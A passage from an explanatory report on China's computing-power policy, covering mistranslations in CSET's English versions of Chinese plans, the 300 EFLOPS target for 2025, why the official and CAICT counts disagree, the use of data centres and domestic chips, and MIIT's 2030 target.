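The character 核 can mean "nuclear" or "verify". "Verify" fits here because the character follows "data disaster prevention" in a passage on emergency management, where it would refer to checking reported damage. 密码 is the everyday word for a password, but also the technical term for cryptography. The technical meaning fits here because MIIT lists the word with privacy-preserving computation and data masking, and the State Council's plan uses it in that sense when it calls for security assessments of cryptographic applications.

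The phrase "global data" appears in a passage about domestic factory networks, connected vehicles, pipelines and power grids. It could cause the most serious misunderstanding, because a reader might conclude that China planned to collect data from around the world. MIIT wanted telecoms data to help officials regulate markets, so "supervision by the market" reverses the meaning.

Only the first error in the table has the Chinese beside it, so a reader with a dictionary could catch that one without opening the original. Readers could spot some of the others from context. For example, the paragraph headed "Big data in information" is about credit from its first sentence. CSET also writes that the industry "will exceed" 1 trillion yuan in 2020, which is odd in a plan from November 2021. China Electronics News reported that MIIT officials gave the figure as a past result at the launch. The line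 on prices uses a formula that CSET translated correctly in the technology market plan, as "market-determined prices".

CSET's translation of the December 2022 Opinions probably has the same kind of error. It gives the rule for public data as "raw data does leave the domain" of its provider, followed by "available but not visible". The two phrases contradict each other unless the first is missing a "not", and without that word the rule permits what the leadership wanted to prevent.

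## How much computing power did the plans call for, and was it built?

China aimed to have more than 300 EFLOPS of computing power by 2025, with 35% of it for AI. One EFLOPS is a billion billion (10^18) floating-point operations per second. China very probably succeeded, since the official total had reached 280 EFLOPS by the end of 2024. Officials then changed how they counted AI computing power, so their 2025 figures can't be compared with the target. Some of the new capacity is poorly used.

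### How the goal became a number

The Outline of March 2021 called for a national system of big data centres with regional hubs, and for supercomputing centres of 1 and 10 EFLOPS, but set no national total for computing power. That July, MIIT's three-year plan for data centres set national targets of more than 120 EFLOPS by the end of 2021 and more than 200 by the end of 2023, as Yang Jie (杨洁, 2021) reported for China Securities Journal in *新型数据中心建设强调提高算力与绿色发展*. MIIT's big data plan of November 2021 repeated the call for hubs and clusters of data centres.

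The State Council's digital economy plan, *“十四五”数字经济发展规划*, put the hubs of a national computing network in eight regions. Four are the urban areas around Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong and Chengdu-Chongqing, and the others are Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia. The plan also called for faster work on "Eastern Data, Western Compute" (东数西算), a project to build computing power in the west, where land and electricity are relatively cheap, for users on the crowded east coast. The project has eight hubs and ten data centre clusters, according to Xinhua's *China unveils action plan for computing power infrastructure development* (2023).

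The compute action plan of October 2023 raised the goal to 300 EFLOPS for 2025.

### The formula and the three measures

The action plan adds up three kinds of computing power:

Compute = general purpose compute + intelligent compute + supercomputing

General purpose compute runs on ordinary processors and handles work such as websites and databases. Intelligent compute uses graphics processors (GPUs) and other accelerators to train and run AI models. Supercomputers mostly do scientific work. MIIT equates 1 EFLOPS with about 2 million laptops. By that measure, the 2025 target equals about 600 million laptops.

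Computing power is only the first of the plan's three measures. The other two are the network's ability to move data and the capacity to store it. CSET's translation has eight targets in an appendix:

| Measure | Indicator | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Total, in EFLOPS | 220 | 260 | 300 |
| Compute | Intelligent compute's share of the total | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| Compute | Number of intelligent computing centres | 30 | 40 | 50 |
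| Network | Key sites with optical transport networks | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Network | Use of newer routing methods such as SRv6 | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Network | Hub clusters' compliance with the latency limit | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Storage | Total, in exabytes (billions of gigabytes) | 1,200 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Storage | Share using advanced technology, such as flash drives | 25% | 28% | 30% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives 55 EFLOPS of intelligent compute in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 105 in 2025. Intelligent compute therefore accounts for 50 of the 80 EFLOPS added between 2023 and 2025. According to CSET's introduction, the plan calls for more supercomputing in particular, but the appendix has no supercomputing target.

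The target for total computing power was not very ambitious. It required growth of 18% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, whereas MIIT's count had risen by about 29% in 2022.

CSET translated two of the measures, 运载力 and 存储力, as "carrying capacity" and "storage capacity", which its translator judged more accurate than the Chinese document's own English terms, "network power" and "storage power". "Carrying capacity" is easier to understand, although English readers lose the parallel between three Chinese terms that all end in 力, "power". "Storage capacity" works less well because MIIT's definition also covers speed, security and energy use. CSET's glossary therefore uses "storage capacity" for both the whole measure and one of its four components.

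### Building in the west

MIIT and its partners wanted new intelligent computing centres mainly in the western hubs and in places that already had a strong AI industry. Distance adds a delay that no equipment can remove, because light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. This delay matters less for training a model, which can take weeks, than for high-frequency trading or controlling a factory machine.

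Under the plan's latency limits, data should take no more than 1 millisecond to travel between important computing sites in a city, and no more than 5 milliseconds between important sites in the national hubs. For links between hub clusters, the limit is 1.5 times the theoretical minimum for the route. For tasks that need a fast response, the plan promotes "edge" computing, which puts smaller facilities close to users.

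Planners were also worried about empty data centres. In CSET's English, the government should monitor "data center availability rates (上架率)" and "strengthen the demonstration of planned new projects" where the overall rate is below 50%. This is hard to follow because 上架率 is the share of racks that are occupied, whereas the "availability" of a data centre normally means the share of time it is working. "Demonstration", for which CSET doesn't print the Chinese, is probably a translation of 论证, which here would mean making the case for a project. So a region with more than half its racks empty must justify building more.

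In July 2024 the government made the test much stricter. Under *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划* (2024), a plan to cut data centres' energy use, a city should in principle plan no new clusters or large data centres if its existing centres have been running for at least a year and have occupancy below 50%. The same plan set a target of 60% occupancy nationwide by the end of 2025. MIIT's 2021 plan had set a target of average utilization above 60% by the end of 2023, so if the two terms mean the same thing, progress had been slower than MIIT hoped.

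The goal for the hubs also seems to have weakened. In 2021, MIIT called for them to hold more than 70% of the country's computing power by 2023. The 2024 plan called for at least 60% of new capacity to go to the hubs' regions, which on its own would not bring their share of the total to 70%.

### Chips and storage made in China

The action plan encourages "independently controllable" solutions and the use of "secure and trustworthy" hardware and software. It calls for pilot tests of key technologies, with a focus on processors, GPUs, operating systems and storage. It is more direct about storage, encouraging operators of critical information infrastructure to use Chinese devices. It also promotes domestic components in all-flash storage machines. But the plan sets no quota for domestic chips, and none of its eight targets measures where equipment comes from.

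The plan includes open competitions for technical breakthroughs as one way to close the gap. CSET's translation of the February 2025 MIIT notice includes the task list for one such competition.

### Why the counts disagree

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which comes under MIIT, publishes its own estimates, and CSET has translated two of its white papers. The *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) puts China's total at 135 EFLOPS, and the *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) puts it at 202. Zhong's *Green Plan to Boost Computing Power* (2023) gives official figures of 180 EFLOPS in 2022 and 197 in mid-2023, both lower than CAICT's 202 even though they are for later dates. Three differences between the official and CAICT figures explain most of this apparent decline.

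The 202 EFLOPS figure is for 2021, although the white paper was published in November 2022. CSET's introduction says China's computing power grew faster than the world average "in 2022", but the growth rates in the text, about 50% for China and 44% for the world, are for 2021. The earlier figure of 135 EFLOPS must be for 2020, because 50% growth from there gives 202.

CAICT estimates the computing power of the equipment companies have bought. It multiplies the number of servers shipped in each of the past six years by the average computing power of a server that year, then adds the results. This gives 95 EFLOPS of general purpose compute and 104 of intelligent compute, and CAICT adds 3 more for supercomputers. The estimate includes servers in company back offices and servers that have been switched off. MIIT counts infrastructure such as data centres, and its figure for 2021, which CAICT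 also prints, is 140 EFLOPS. With that figure, the official series rises as expected, from 140 to 180 to 197 EFLOPS.

Computers can store a number in 64, 32 or 16 bits (FP64, FP32 and FP16). Using fewer bits makes each calculation less exact, but an AI chip can usually do many more of them per second. This loss of precision does little harm to AI models, but many scientific simulations need FP64. The same chip can therefore have very different speed ratings depending on the format.

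CAICT converts its worldwide figures to FP32. It must do the same for China, since it gives China 45% of the world's intelligent compute, and its figure for China, 104, is 45% of its global total of 232. The action plan doesn't specify a precision, but Shenzhen's local version, *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）*, does. Its 2025 targets are 14 EFLOPS of general purpose compute in FP32, 25 of intelligent compute in FP16 and 2 of supercomputing in FP64. Adding them up with the national formula gives 41 EFLOPS, but figures at different precisions can't be meaningfully added without conversion.

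Mixing the counts leads to absurd conclusions. CAICT estimated that China had 104 EFLOPS of intelligent compute in 2021, almost exactly what the action plan hoped to reach in 2025. Yicai Global's *China Has Large-Scale But Weak AI Computing Power, Experts Say* reports that the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur estimated 155.2 EFLOPS for 2021.

### The result in 2025

The last official total on the old scale is for the end of 2024, when China had 280 EFLOPS, including 90 (32%) of intelligent compute, according to Huanqiu's *互联互通推动算力随需获取* (2025). All three figures beat the plan's targets for that year. Searches turned up no comparable total for the end of 2025, but China very likely reached the target of 300, since it needed only 20 EFLOPS more and had added 83 in the eighteen months to the end of 2024.

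The official figure for intelligent compute then jumped to 788 EFLOPS by June 2025. MIIT vice minister Xiong Jijun announced it at a conference covered in Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). Nobody could have added that much capacity in six months. The most likely explanation is a change from measuring in FP32 to FP16, and 788 is close to the 725.3 EFLOPS that IDC and Inspur estimated for 2024, as reported by Gu Yekai (谷业凯, 2025).

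A more complete count may also explain part of the difference between the two official figures. The central government ordered a national survey of computing facilities as they stood on 31 March 2025, which falls between the dates of those figures. Shanghai's notice to local companies, *关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025), asks for details of existing, unfinished and planned facilities and warns against false reporting.

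The official figure for China's intelligent compute at the end of 2025 is 1,590 EFLOPS. An MIIT vice minister announced it in January, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). The National Data Administration's annual report gives the same figure and specifies FP16, as Gao Kang reported in *我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026). This figure can't be compared directly with the target of 105, so it doesn't show that China beat the target fifteen times over.

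IDC and Inspur's figure for 2024 is about eight times the official 90. At that ratio, 1,590 would be just under 200 EFLOPS on the old scale, nearly double the target. But the two counts may cover different machines, so the ratio could be very inaccurate.

Storage was close to its target too. It grew from 1,080 exabytes in mid-2023 to more than 1,680 in mid-2025, and at that pace would have passed 1,800 by the end of 2025.

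### Idle machines and scarce chips

Building the capacity was easier than using it well. A later CAICT report, *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025), found that use of AI computing centres varied widely and that those led by local governments or state-owned platforms in particular needed to deliver more value. The report's preface gives no utilization rate, and rack occupancy is not a substitute because a full rack may contain idle servers.

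Small, scattered centres are part of the difficulty. According to CAICT, pretraining a large foundation model takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips, while smaller centres are suited to training small models or running finished ones. China had 42 clusters of 10,000 chips or more by the end of 2025. MIIT plans to connect the smaller centres. *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025) aims for common standards by 2026 and a basic nationwide link between public computing resources by 2028, so that users can find spare capacity wherever it is. In September 2026 MIIT announced that it could monitor computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

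China can have idle computing centres and a shortage of good chips at the same time, because a developer who needs thousands of the fastest processors gains little from a half-empty centre with older ones. DigiChina's *Forum* on the 15th Five-Year Plan notes that the United States and its partners have restricted China's access to advanced chips since the Outline came out. Chinese companies released several AI chips in 2025, but Xiong was still calling for faster breakthroughs in GPUs that August. In *我国新一代信息技术产业发展回顾与展望* (2026), Wu Hequan and colleagues list China's remaining weaknesses as a shortage of domestically made core components, outdated processes for making advanced chips and dependence on foreign high-end software.

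Server figures can hide this dependence. CAICT's 2022 white paper put Chinese brands' share of the domestic AI server market at 85%, but a Chinese-branded server can contain American chips. The 2025 survey asked companies how many chips they had and what share were domestic. Their answers would be a much better measure.

### The target for 2030

MIIT published its plan for the information and communications industry, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), on 7 September 2026. The plan's target is 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent compute in 2030, up from 1,590 in 2025, or about 44% growth a year. The total had already reached 2,185 EFLOPS by the time of the announcement, according to *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (Ma, 2026).

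The new plan's 2030 target is almost certainly in FP16. The plan doesn't specify a precision, but its starting figure of 1,590 is the same one the National Data Administration gives in FP16. The target can't be compared with the action plan's 300 EFLOPS, which also included general-purpose compute and supercomputing. The new plan has no target for the three combined.

MIIT's plan for 2026–2030 continues much of the earlier policy, with more use of Chinese chips, better utilization and a national computing network. It calls for larger clusters, some with 100,000 chips or more, and early research on computing in space. Planned investment in information infrastructure by telecoms operators and larger internet companies barely rises, from 3.7 trillion yuan in 2021–2025 to 3.8 trillion in 2026–2030. To get six times the intelligent compute for about the same money, MIIT must expect much cheaper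 computing, a shift of spending away from items such as 5G masts, or a lot of investment by other companies.
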